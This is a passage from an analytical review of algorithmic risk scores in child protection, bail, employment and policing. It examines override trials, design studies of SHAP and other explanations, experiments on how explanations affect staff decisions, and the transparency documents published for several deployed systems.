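Workers in this trial knew their tool's inputs and target, so they were better informed than Allegheny's screeners. Their training included examples of when to disregard the score. For instance, state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no recorded history. A high score, on the other hand, does not justify an investigation if the allegation would not legally count as maltreatment. Grimon and Mills suggest that knowing the inputs helped workers use the score well. That is plausible, but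 the trial can't show how much the training contributed, because the same trained workers handled both groups of families.

### Weaker results from two other counties

The Douglas County trial, which produced the meeting transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues studied, was less conclusive. Grimon and Mills summarize a 2022 version of the results by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children. The county also assigned the score by team and day, not by family, so a family reported three times could have been discussed with the score once and without it twice. Many referrals concern families reported before, so this mixing blurs any difference in outcomes between the groups.

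Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county where only morning teams could see scores. The county supplied about 130,000 records, but the main estimates use 6,845. In the model with the most controls, use of the score was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in the share of low-risk referrals investigated, but the evidence that the effect was specific to that group is weak. The score did not increase investigations of high-risk referrals. Over time, teams consulted the score more often but its effect faded, perhaps because they had learned from it or had learned to disregard it.

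This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The county's time records were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon meetings held before the county introduced the tool, or check whether morning teams had always decided differently. Afterward, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. That difference is in the opposite direction from the effect the study reports. Vaithianathan also led the tool's development.

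### Whose overrides improve on the score

An average can hide large differences between the people who override a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Their overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. The paper adjusts for this and reports that about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking but uninformative details.

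This supports Green's doubts about human oversight more than the child protection studies do. It also suggests that discretion helps mainly when the decision-maker has extra information and can tell which of it matters. Allegheny's screeners had a caller's detailed account of the family, while a judge in a brief bail hearing may learn little beyond what is in the defendant's record.

*Predicting Re-Employment* (2023), by van den Berg and colleagues, compared three forecasts of whether newly unemployed people in Germany would find work within six months: one from a machine-learning model trained on official records, one from the person's caseworker and one from the jobseeker. The human forecasts sometimes contained information that the model had missed. This gives agencies a reason to ask caseworkers for their view, but it doesn't show that caseworkers would choose the right cases to override.

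### What the studies did not vary

None of these studies told some staff more about the model than others and compared their decisions. In Allegheny County, the displayed number was sometimes wrong, but all screeners knew equally little about how the tool had produced it. In Larimer County, staff either had a score or did not. The bail study compared judges with one another, but not by what explanation they had received.

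Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county whose display grouped scores into colored categories from green to red. They compared referrals just below and just above each boundary, which had almost the same estimated risk. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams investigated referrals just inside red more often than those just inside orange. The color gave teams almost no new information about the family and none about the model, but it seems to have affected their decisions.

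The studies of deployed scores therefore measure the effect of having a score, not of understanding it. A trial of SHAP explanations varied what users saw about how a model produced its output, but the larger studies of child protection and bail did not. Grimon and Mills leave the effects of presenting the information differently to future research. Testing an explanation in their trial would have required a third group of families, whose screening teams saw both the score and an explanation of it.

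## Explanations that staff asked for in design studies

Researchers in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Estonia asked staff who work with risk scores what an explanation of a score should contain, either by showing them sketches or by asking them to draw their own. None of the studies measured whether an explanation improved decisions. The researchers did record how staff would read each kind of explanation, and some of those readings were wrong.

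### Five kinds of explanation

A general feature list tells the screener which data the model uses to score children, sometimes ranked by importance. The list is the same for every child. To rank the features, an analyst can shuffle the values of one feature, such as the number of referrals, among past cases and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

A display of case-specific factors shows what raised or lowered this child's score. A what-if display recalculates the score after the user changes an input, or searches for changes that would alter the result. A display of similar past cases shows what happened to the earlier children whose features most closely match this child's. An uncertainty display gives a range for how far off the score could be, or warns that the model was trained on few cases like this one.

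### How SHAP divides a prediction

Identifying the factors behind a particular case's score requires a rule for deciding how much each feature contributed. The most common rule is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which comes from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction among them.

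Suppose an invented model has two features, A and B, and an average prediction of 10 percent. For one person, the prediction is 20 percent if the software uses their value for A and averages over other people's values for B. It is 14 percent with only their value for B, and 30 percent with both. That leaves 20 points to divide between the features, but how much each one adds depends on which the software uses first.

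| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| B, then A | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 13 | 7 |

The two SHAP values sum to the 20-point difference. On their own, A adds 10 points and B adds 4, so the other 6 appear only when the two occur together. SHAP splits those 6 points equally by convention, since nothing in the data shows that half of the joint effect belongs to A. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software takes shortcuts or samples some of them.

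The calculation is simpler for a model that adds up weighted features, like the lasso models in Colorado. If a feature is independent of the others, its share depends only on how far its value is from the average, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains. On the scale of the weighted sum *z*,

*share = w × (x − average x)*.

Measuring each factor against the average can make a worrying fact look reassuring. Suppose each past referral adds 0.2 to *z*, and the average child in the database has five. A child with three past referrals gets a share of 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4, so the display shows the referrals lowering the risk. The same three referrals raise *z* by 0.6 compared with a child who has none. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. In MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, the computer scientist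 Alexandra Zytek warned that a screener who sees such a result may stop trusting a model that is working properly. Labeling the bar "3 past referrals (average 5)" would at least show the baseline.

### Causes and correlated features

A SHAP value shows how much a feature contributed to the model's score, not whether the feature causes the outcome. If feature A is a parent's missed appointments, a share of 13 points does not mean that keeping the appointments would cut the child's risk by 13 points, because families who miss appointments may have other problems that would remain.

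When features are correlated, even the description of the model becomes unstable. The value of one feature carries information about the others, and accounting for this can shift importance between them. The ranking can also change when developers retrain the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrained it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

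Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent produced unstable rankings. Averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more separately trained models makes the ranking much more stable, but leaves interchangeable features tied.

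A screener would not notice this from one day to the next, because the county keeps using the same trained model. The lasso creates a more immediate problem. It can keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, so the dropped one gets no share. A screener who sees no bar for a fact may conclude that the score ignores it and adjust for it. If a related feature already carries most of that fact's effect, the adjustment would double count it, which the explanation was meant to prevent.

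### Sibyl: screeners in Larimer County

Screeners in Larimer County wanted to know the reasons for a score. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues watched three teams use scores on old referrals. The teams tended to ignore a score that conflicted with their own judgment or guess at a justification for it. One team said it wished it knew "how we got to the score."

Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the researchers, had developed the county's model, and the team designed five displays for it. Thirteen screeners then tried four of the displays on up to seven written referrals each and reported which displays had helped.

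| Display | What it showed | Helpful, share of 73 case analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific factors | SHAP values as colored bars | 91.8% |
| Past cases with the same score | Their features and removal rate | 20.5% |
| What-if changes | The new score after changing up to four factors | 16.4% |
| General ranking | Each factor's importance across all cases | 0% |
| Similar past cases | Timelines of the closest matches | Left out of the test |

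Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience found the case-specific factors helpful almost as often, in 90.7 percent of their analyses. The margin is large, but this display was the default page, and people who usually decide within minutes may not have looked further. MIT News reported that more than 90 percent of the screeners found the display useful, but the figure is a share of case analyses, not of people.

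The screeners' most common reason for trusting the model, given in 10 of 56 comments, was that the score agreed with their own view. An explanation that people like can therefore raise their trust without improving their decisions. Zytek and colleagues did not measure the quality of the decisions. They could not have checked them against real outcomes, because they had paired real descriptions of alleged abuse with synthetic data for the model.

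Before the test, screeners had objected to being shown similar past cases as explanations. They said their profession discourages deciding a case by comparing it to another, because this can spread bias or make a prediction self-fulfilling. They had also asked for what-if explanations showing how to lower a child's risk, but a model trained only to predict can't provide these. When they saw the mock-up, they worried that people would read the what-ifs as advice, and thought they would better suit supervisors reviewing past decisions.

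Much of the other feedback was about wording. The model had a numerical feature for age and separate yes-or-no features for each age band, so one child's age could appear several times with different effects. The researchers merged these by adding up their shares. They also replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements and cut the default list from more than 400 factors to ten.

The choice of labels is more questionable. The researchers called factors that raise the score "risk factors" and those that lower it "protective factors" because screeners already used these terms. But to a screener, "protective" means that something keeps a child safe. One participant saw two parents' missing birth dates displayed as lowering the risk and could not imagine how they were protective. Missing birth dates don't protect a child, but they can lower the score by hiding a parent's past records.

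Grimon and Mills's later trial in the same county used a plainer screen, which showed each child's score and the removal rate at every score level, but not the factors behind the score.

### Ten ideas for Allegheny's screen

Staff in Allegheny County had resorted to guessing how the model worked. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) talked with 12 call screeners and supervisors there about ten ideas for improving the tool's screen, though not everyone had time to consider all ten.

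All eight people asked about it liked the idea of adding or removing information before the tool calculated a score. They wanted to leave out dead relatives and others no longer in the child's life, and one supervisor wanted to discount a father's jail term from ten years earlier. Two screeners worried about introducing their own bias. Staff suggested that supervisors should see both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change. That would record the screener's extra knowledge. But an adjusted score would need its own testing, because a model that is well calibrated on complete records may be poorly calibrated once staff choose which records to remove.

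Six of eight people wanted to see the factors the model had used alongside those it could not take into account. One supervisor said the case for an override would be stronger if the main factors were irrelevant to the case at hand. Six of seven also saw some use in a prompt about factors they might have overlooked.

The screeners did not think a factor's name was enough. One imagined reading that this was a mother's fourth referral and wanted to know what was in the reports, since all four might concern the same incident or come from people reporting each other in retaliation. Databases often reduce such details to a count. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers have begun exploring whether software can draw this context from caseworkers' written notes. Another screener asked only to know "what data sources it's using," which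 the county had already published.

Staff were divided over being shown similar past cases. Six of the nine people asked thought these would be at least somewhat useful, for example to support a difficult recommendation or make decisions more consistent. Others objected to comparing families at all. "I'm not dealing with your neighbor," one supervisor said. The same objection applies to any risk score, however well it is explained, because every score comes from earlier families with similar records. Some staff made the narrower complaint that the matches ignored details that decide whether a child enters placement, which better data could partly fix.

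Screeners also had mixed reactions to seeing statistical uncertainty. The researchers drew a probability curve over the 1–20 scale to show that the score could fall within a range. A few screeners thought a wide curve would make them read the referral more closely. Others said they would just use the peak, or found the curve confusing. One thought it showed whether past reports had proved true. A risk estimate already expresses uncertainty about the child's future, and it isn't obvious what a screener should do with a curve that shows uncertainty about the estimate itself.

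Staff preferred a warning that said the case was unusual and listed what was odd about it, such as the lack of a named perpetrator. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioral health problems who got a low score because another county had provided the treatment. Cases like this make the warning appealing, but its main limit is that software may have no sign that records exist in another county, even though it can easily flag an empty field. A supervisor also pointed out that anyone reading the referral would notice a missing perpetrator without help.

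Staff were reacting to sketches, and nobody used the ideas on a real case. Their reactions also came years after the tool's launch. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025) notes that most such research starts after deployment, when it is hard to make the structural changes that workers suggest. For example, staff complained that the model predicts removal while they assess immediate danger, and a new screen would not fix that.

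### Estonian consultants who already had the factors

Staff at Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund already see the kind of case-specific factors that Larimer's screeners liked. The fund's OTT tool, in use since 2020, estimates a client's chance of finding a job within 180 days and lists the main factors that raise or lower it. For *Explaining It Your Way* (2024), Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues held a one-day workshop with two employment consultants and three case managers from one department.

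All five worked with OTT, and its predictions usually matched their own. But they did not understand why the listed factors mattered, so they rarely mentioned the results to clients. One said that being unable to explain a prediction "won't make a good impression on my client."

The participants split into two groups to design a better screen. Both groups chose short text that would appear only when they clicked on a factor, because they already had plenty of charts and could copy text into a client's action plan. They also wanted a way to flag when OTT had missed something, and training in how it works. Weitz and colleagues recommend giving the general explanation in training and the case-specific one during meetings with clients. Larimer's screeners had also thought the general ranking belonged in training.

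The sample texts show how easily a prediction can turn into a claim about causes. For a client in a rural area without a driver's license, one version said that such people are statistically less likely to find work, and another said that the client could reach fewer workplaces. OTT's data can support the first statement, but the second, though plausible, comes from the consultant's own knowledge and not from the model. The participants also wanted suggestions for clients, such as getting a license. To justify that advice, the fund would need evidence that the license itself helps people find work.

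What-if advice may be unusable when a model is large. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, examined a welfare fraud model that the city of Rotterdam stopped using in 2021. The model had 315 features, and one method generated what-ifs that changed as many as 70 features at once. From published documents and the model itself, the researchers concluded that explanations could reasonably reduce only two of five hazards: misinterpreted results and poorly handled complaints. Explanations could not, for example, repair bad data or stop the city from repeatedly investigating the same people.

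The explanations people want also depend on their job. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed a screen for social counselors, who help clients challenge the results of a welfare fraud model. The counselors prioritized information about procedures and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. Larimer's screeners rarely found a similar tool helpful, but they had a few minutes to decide on a referral and were not preparing a challenge.

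### What a vendor would have to supply

None of these explanations requires a vendor to hand over its code. Some methods for producing case-specific factors and what-ifs send the model altered cases and record the scores, without examining its inner workings. A vendor could run these methods on its own computers and give the agency only the results.

| Explanation | What the vendor must supply | What it reveals about a secret model |
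|---|---|---|
| General feature list | Feature names in plain language | Which data it uses, but no weights |
| Case-specific factors | Each feature's share, with the average for comparison | Little from one case, but possibly the weights from many |
| What-if changes | A way to rescore altered cases | More with each attempt |
| Similar past cases | Nothing, if the agency matches its own records | Almost nothing, though users see other families' histories |
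| Uncertainty: error rates | Only the scores, which the agency can compare with outcomes | Almost nothing |
| Uncertainty: unusual cases | A summary of the training data | Which kinds of cases the model learned from |

Exact SHAP values can reveal a simple model's weights. In the earlier example, a child with three past referrals had a SHAP value of −0.4 for that factor, and a child with eight would have 0.6. Anyone who saw both could calculate the weight as (0.6 + 0.4) / (8 − 3) = 0.2. Bars without numbers reveal less, and a short list of the top factors reveals even less.

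Larimer County's agreement with the university developers keeps secret which features the lasso selected. Screeners who used Sibyl every day would gradually learn which ones those were, because a dropped feature never gets a bar. The county would have to relax the agreement or give up the display its screeners liked best.

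## Experiments on how explanations change decisions

Screeners in Larimer County found SHAP explanations helpful, but nobody checked whether the explanations improved their decisions. Researchers did check this in a European public employment service by comparing counselors' ratings with what later happened to the jobseekers.

### Six job centers, with and without reasons

The researchers do not name the country, though the counselors' screens were in Portuguese. Unemployed people must register with the service to receive benefits, and the counselor who registers them has to rate their risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Long-term unemployment means being involuntarily out of work for a year or more.

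Employment services have traditionally used simple statistical models for this because they seem easy to interpret. Some of the same researchers had already reported in *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* that caseworkers may not understand even these simple models. For the experiment, the team built a more complex XGBoost model with 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job center. No vendor was involved, and the team withheld explanations of the model's predictions from some counselors only to measure what difference the explanations made.

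The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six centers. All the counselors saw the new model's rating and the probability behind it, and the rating from an older model that the service's rules required them to view. At three centers, with 79 counselors, the screen also listed the six factors that SHAP had ranked as most important in the case. The 77 counselors at the other three centers did not see this list. Every counselor could keep the new model's rating or replace it, and then rated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021, when it was clear who had stayed unemployed for a year.

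High ratings came with a list of the six factors that had raised the risk most, low ratings with the six that had lowered it most, and medium ratings with three of each. A counselor who saw a high rating was therefore shown none of the factors that had lowered the risk, and a balanced list might have had a different effect. All the counselors had attended a session where the researchers presented the system and answered questions, so the experiment measures what SHAP adds for people who already know something about the tool.

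*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), the first report on the experiment, found that the explanations slightly raised counselors' confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Two later papers looked for larger effects in particular kinds of cases.

### Confidence and the counselors' own beliefs

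Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, asked whether counselors felt surer of a rating when the explanation matched what they already believed. The researchers inferred those beliefs by using a lasso regression to find the seven facts about jobseekers that best predicted counselors' final ratings, including age, earlier long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. For each case, they counted how many of the seven were among the six factors SHAP listed. For centers without explanations, they used the factors SHAP would have listed.

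The explanations' effect on confidence was 0.284 points higher in cases with at least four matches than in cases with none. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. Their regression gives these average confidence levels:

| What counselors saw | No matches | Four or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Rating and SHAP factors | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +0.03 |

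Matching explanations hardly raised confidence. Almost the whole effect comes from cases in which nothing on the list matched, where the explanation made counselors less sure. This is less worrying than overconfidence would be, because a counselor who sees six unexpected reasons for a rating has some grounds for doubting it. Cases with no matches also seem to have been rare, judging by the standard errors. The effect fell to 0.08 points when the researchers added cases with one match to the comparison group, and to 0.03 when they added cases with two.

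The researchers acknowledge a flaw in their measure of belief. Counselors chose their final rating after seeing the model's, so the seven facts partly reflect what the model weighted heavily. As a second measure, the researchers looked for facts that led counselors to depart from the model, which are better evidence of what counselors themselves thought. When the counselor raised the rating, having at least two such facts on the list had an effect of about 0.27 points. When the counselor lowered it, the effect was about 0.10 points and only borderline significant.

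Wan and colleagues worry that uneven confidence could lead to unfair decisions. If two jobseekers have the same high risk and the service can help only one, a counselor may choose the one whose rating feels more certain. The researchers did not test whether this happened.

### When the list included a college education

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) examined whether explanations made the ratings in the experiment less accurate. They first looked for a feature on which the counselors and the model disagreed, and college education was the only one with a clear conflict. At the centers without explanations, the model tended to give college-educated jobseekers a higher risk, and counselors tended to lower those ratings.

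The researchers then took the 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. A final rating of high counted as correct if the person stayed unemployed for at least a year, and a rating of medium or low counted as correct if the person did not. When college education was not among the six factors, counselors with explanations were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counselors without them. When it was among the six, the gap widened by another 10.4 points, with a standard error of 3.0. The paper's coefficients also allow a breakdown by what the counselor did:

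| Change in accuracy with SHAP, in percentage points | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| All high ratings | −3.5 | −13.9 |
| Counselor kept the high rating | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Counselor lowered it | +2.3 | −19.2 |

The loss was largest when the counselor lowered the rating of someone whose college education was on the list. The researchers suggest that the list drew counselors' attention to the factor they disagreed with and away from the others. A counselor who thinks it absurd that a degree raises the risk of unemployment may reject the whole rating, even though five other factors support it.

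The counselors' optimism about graduates seems to have been partly justified. At the centers without explanations, ratings that counselors lowered were generally right 43 percentage points less often than ratings they kept. The difference was 16 points for jobseekers whose college education would have been on the list. For similar jobseekers at the centers with explanations, it was 28 points. The explanations may therefore have made the counselors' judgment of graduates worse. This is tentative because explanations could also have changed which ratings counselors chose to lower, so the lowered ratings in the two groups may not be comparable.

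Counselors were not especially confident in these weaker decisions. When the explanation listed college education, those who kept the high rating were about 0.17 points more confident than counterparts who saw no explanation, while those who lowered it were slightly less confident.

The accuracy measure has two problems. The pandemic began partway through the experiment and probably kept many people out of work for longer, which would have made high ratings right more often than usual. The ratings also affect the outcome. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) reports that counselors use the assessed risk to decide what support to assign. If a correct high rating leads to training that gets the person a job, the rating counts as a mistake. Neither problem would distort the comparison if it affected both groups of centers equally,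 but nobody can be sure that it did.

These losses fit the negligible overall effect in the first report. The six centers recorded about 44,900 registrations during the experiment, and roughly one in eight had a high rating. Even a loss of 5 points in that group would lower overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

### What six centers can show

The researchers assigned whole centers to see explanations because technical limits prevented them from assigning individual counselors. This avoided the risk that colleagues in the same office would show one another the lists, but it left very few centers to compare.

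There are only 20 ways to choose three centers out of six. Even if the explanations had no effect, the division the researchers drew would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that makes the explanations look most harmful. A test based on the actual randomization therefore can't produce a p-value below 0.05, or below 0.10 if it allows for effects in either direction. The 2022 paper instead tested significance by redrawing individual cases, as if the researchers had assigned each jobseeker separately. The 2024 paper describes no adjustment for the small number of centers. Both report p-values below 0.01, which make the results look more certain than they are.

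The 10.4-point estimate is partly protected against this problem because it compares different cases within the same centers. If one center had weaker counselors, they would do worse with all jobseekers, and the difference would cancel out. It would not cancel out if some centers were better at judging graduates in particular, as a city office that sees graduates every day might be.

An invented figure shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, even without explanations, the gap in accuracy between graduates and other jobseekers varies from center to center with a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing three centers with three others then adds this much uncertainty:

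*5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.1 points*

Combined with the reported standard error of 3.0, the total is

*√(4.1² + 3.0²) ≈ 5.1 points.*

The estimate of 10.4 would then be about twice its standard error. With only six centers, it would have to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centers are unlikely to explain their results on confidence, because the effect grew with the number of matches. They also found no significant difference between the two groups of counselors in age, education, tenure or gender, although the groups differed in how many jobseekers they saw each month. This suggests the counselors were broadly similar, but it is little evidence about local job markets, which could also have differed.

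The evidence is weakest for the 3.5-point loss in cases where the list did not include a college education, because that figure comes entirely from comparing one set of centers with another. The additional 10.4-point loss is more credible. It is a good reason to test explanations before introducing them widely, but it is not enough to show that SHAP generally harms counselors' decisions. The finding of a negligible overall effect is just as uncertain, because a difference between the centers could have hidden a benefit.

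### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

The employment study had to infer what counselors believed, but an experiment with Dutch police controlled whether the advice fitted the officers' professional experience. For *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen invited about 400 street-level officers to an online survey, and 124 of them completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing.

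In each scenario the suspects were fleeing, and the officer had to choose which of two places to go to in order to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place would fit their experience. ATM robbers usually escape by highway in fast cars, for example, so officers would expect to be sent near the highway. The survey randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether it gave a one-sentence reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

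| Recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted police experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against police experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was about 0.38 points higher when the recommendation fitted the officers' experience. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28 percent higher odds of following the recommendation, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 62 percent. The researchers conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

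They also write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. This is too strong, because average trust in the recommendations that went against experience was still above the midpoint of the scale. Trusting advice more when it matches your own view isn't necessarily a bias, either. If officers have good reason to expect the robbers on the highway, a recommendation to go elsewhere is more likely to be wrong. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers' trust was misplaced.

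The result on explanations is less clear than the headline of "no effect" suggests. Giving a reason raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so the experiment can't rule out that a reason matters as much as agreement did. The reasons were also weak. One was that robbers often flee by highway, which officers already know.

A later experiment, reported in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and laypeople. The combined version increased the former officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions, and none of the versions helped people develop appropriate trust. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) describe appropriate reliance in police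 work as a middle course between stubbornly rejecting a system's recommendations and complacently accepting them. An agency can't tell from a trust survey whether its staff rely on a system appropriately, because trust in a bad recommendation also raises the score.

### People who saw the weights and missed the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people a model's weights helps them find its errors. Its four experiments involved 3,800 laypeople recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

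Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better by copying the model.

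To test whether people noticed errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how odd the combination was, so its price was far too high. People who could see this weight had the information needed to spot the error, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices closer to the national average.

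In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the weights made no clear difference. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. Their fourth experiment tested the first part of this explanation. Half of the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the price less than people who did not. People who saw the message corrected it more, and the weights no longer made a significant difference.

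A screener's task differs from pricing apartments, and a screener who uses the same model for years has more time to get used to its weights. But some evidence also comes from experienced employees. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied a large multinational fashion company. Employees were more likely to accept recommendations from an algorithm they could not interpret than from one they could, and they performed better with the uninterpretable one when uncertainty was high.

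Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen had earlier tested risk scores on laypeople. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked Mechanical Turk workers to make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial. Green and Chen built the risk models themselves. The pretrial model used five features, including age and previous arrests, to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

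Green and Chen presented the scores in several ways and judged the results by three standards. People should predict more accurately with the score than without it. They should be able to tell how accurate they and the model are, and rely on the model accordingly. They should also respond to the score in the same way whatever the race or sex of the person being scored. Almost every presentation met the first standard, but none met the other two. Participants could not judge the model's performance, did not rely on it more when it performed better, and showed racial bias in how they used it. Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers may behave differently from the participants.

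### Telling people what the model lacks

These results are weak evidence that staff should be told nothing, because the experiments tested very different kinds of information. Balakrishnan and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in sales forecasting experiments where people saw which features an algorithm used.

| Information | What the user learns | Who took part | Effect on decisions |
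|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP factors | Which facts moved this score most | Employment counselors | Negligible overall, perhaps harmful in some cases |
| Weights | How the model treats each feature | Laypeople | Smaller corrections of a large error in three of four experiments |
| Warning about an unusual case | What to look at again | Laypeople | Larger corrections of the error |
| List of features | Which facts the model used and which it lacked | Online participants | 25 percent less error |

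SHAP factors and weights describe how the model used its inputs, but the user still has to work out which relevant facts were left out. A feature list makes that easier, and a warning points directly to the part of the case that needs attention. This would explain why the list and the warning helped, and it fits the earlier reasoning about double counting.

The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the participants in the successful experiments were not public employees and their tasks were set up so that people could improve on the algorithm. In the forecasting experiments, people had useful information that the algorithm lacked. In the apartment experiment, the researchers put the warning only on apartments they had designed to make the model err. A system in real use would also flag unusual cases that the model had scored correctly, and staff might then override good scores. Before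 adopting such a warning, an agency would need to count how many of the flagged cases the model had scored correctly and how many it had scored incorrectly.

A general claim such as "this model is 80 percent accurate" seems unlikely to make staff rely on a score to the right degree. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people relied on algorithms described as inaccurate, and trusted algorithms that were described as accurate but produced random output. Giving the error rate for each score may work better, but none of these experiments tested that on frontline staff.

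Training is also largely untested. All the employment counselors attended the same information session, so the experiment can't measure the session's effect, and the Larimer County trial had the same limitation. Wan and colleagues recommend explaining to counselors why the model associates a college education with higher risk, and telling them afterward whether they or the model had been right. The counselors in the experiment received no such feedback, so any who wrongly lowered graduates' ratings had no way to discover the mistake.

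An agency could test the alternatives fairly easily. It could give some offices only the model's score, others a one-page sheet on the model's features and error rates, and others the sheet plus feedback on past decisions. It would need more offices than the employment experiment had. If five of ten offices receive the sheet, there are 252 ways to choose which offices receive it, instead of 20, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value falls from 0.10 to about 0.008.

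## What manuals, registers and impact assessments disclose

Much of the material for a one-page sheet on a risk score already exists. Vendors write manuals for the staff who use their tools, agencies publish accounts of how researchers built a model, and some governments have officials fill in a standard form about each system. How much a user can learn from these documents varies greatly, and the person looking at the score may not see a document even if it is online.

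COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, comes with a manual for probation officers and other users, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), written by the tool's then owner, Northpointe (now equivant). Allegheny County has published a methodology report for each version of its child protection tool, and a summary for general readers, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). In Britain, DWP used a standard government form, the Algorithmic Transparency Record, to describe its model for checking requests for benefit advances. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) answered a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system that sorts visitor visa applications. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined that assessment together with a peer review of the system by Canada's National Research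 Council.

| Item | COMPAS guide | Allegheny documents | UK advances record | Canadian visa assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A new offense within two years, for the general score | Removal from home within two years | Fraud risk in a request | None stated; sorts applications by complexity |
| Features | The main factors in each score | More than 100, from 21 data sources | Development data withheld | Little detail |
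| Weights | The letter "w" | Enough to see which way a feature moves the score | Model architecture withheld | None, though the peer review identifies a decision tree |
| Error rates | AUC from seven studies | AUC, and removal rates for the highest and lowest scores | About three times as effective as random selection | Bias testing described, but many of the records unpublished |
| Known failures | Surprising scores; domestic and sexual assault | Deleted reports and duplicate identities | Uneven flagging by age and nationality, in a separate assessment | Few past refusals to learn from, according to the peer review |
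| Last validation | Studies from 2008 to 2011 | Second version, by 2019 | Fairness assessment, 2025 | Peer review, 2018 |

The Allegheny documents cover the most topics, and the two government forms disclose the least about how a model works. DWP deliberately withheld details, and the Canadian questionnaire has few questions about them. Vendor secrecy can't explain why the forms disclose less, because DWP and IRCC control their own models.

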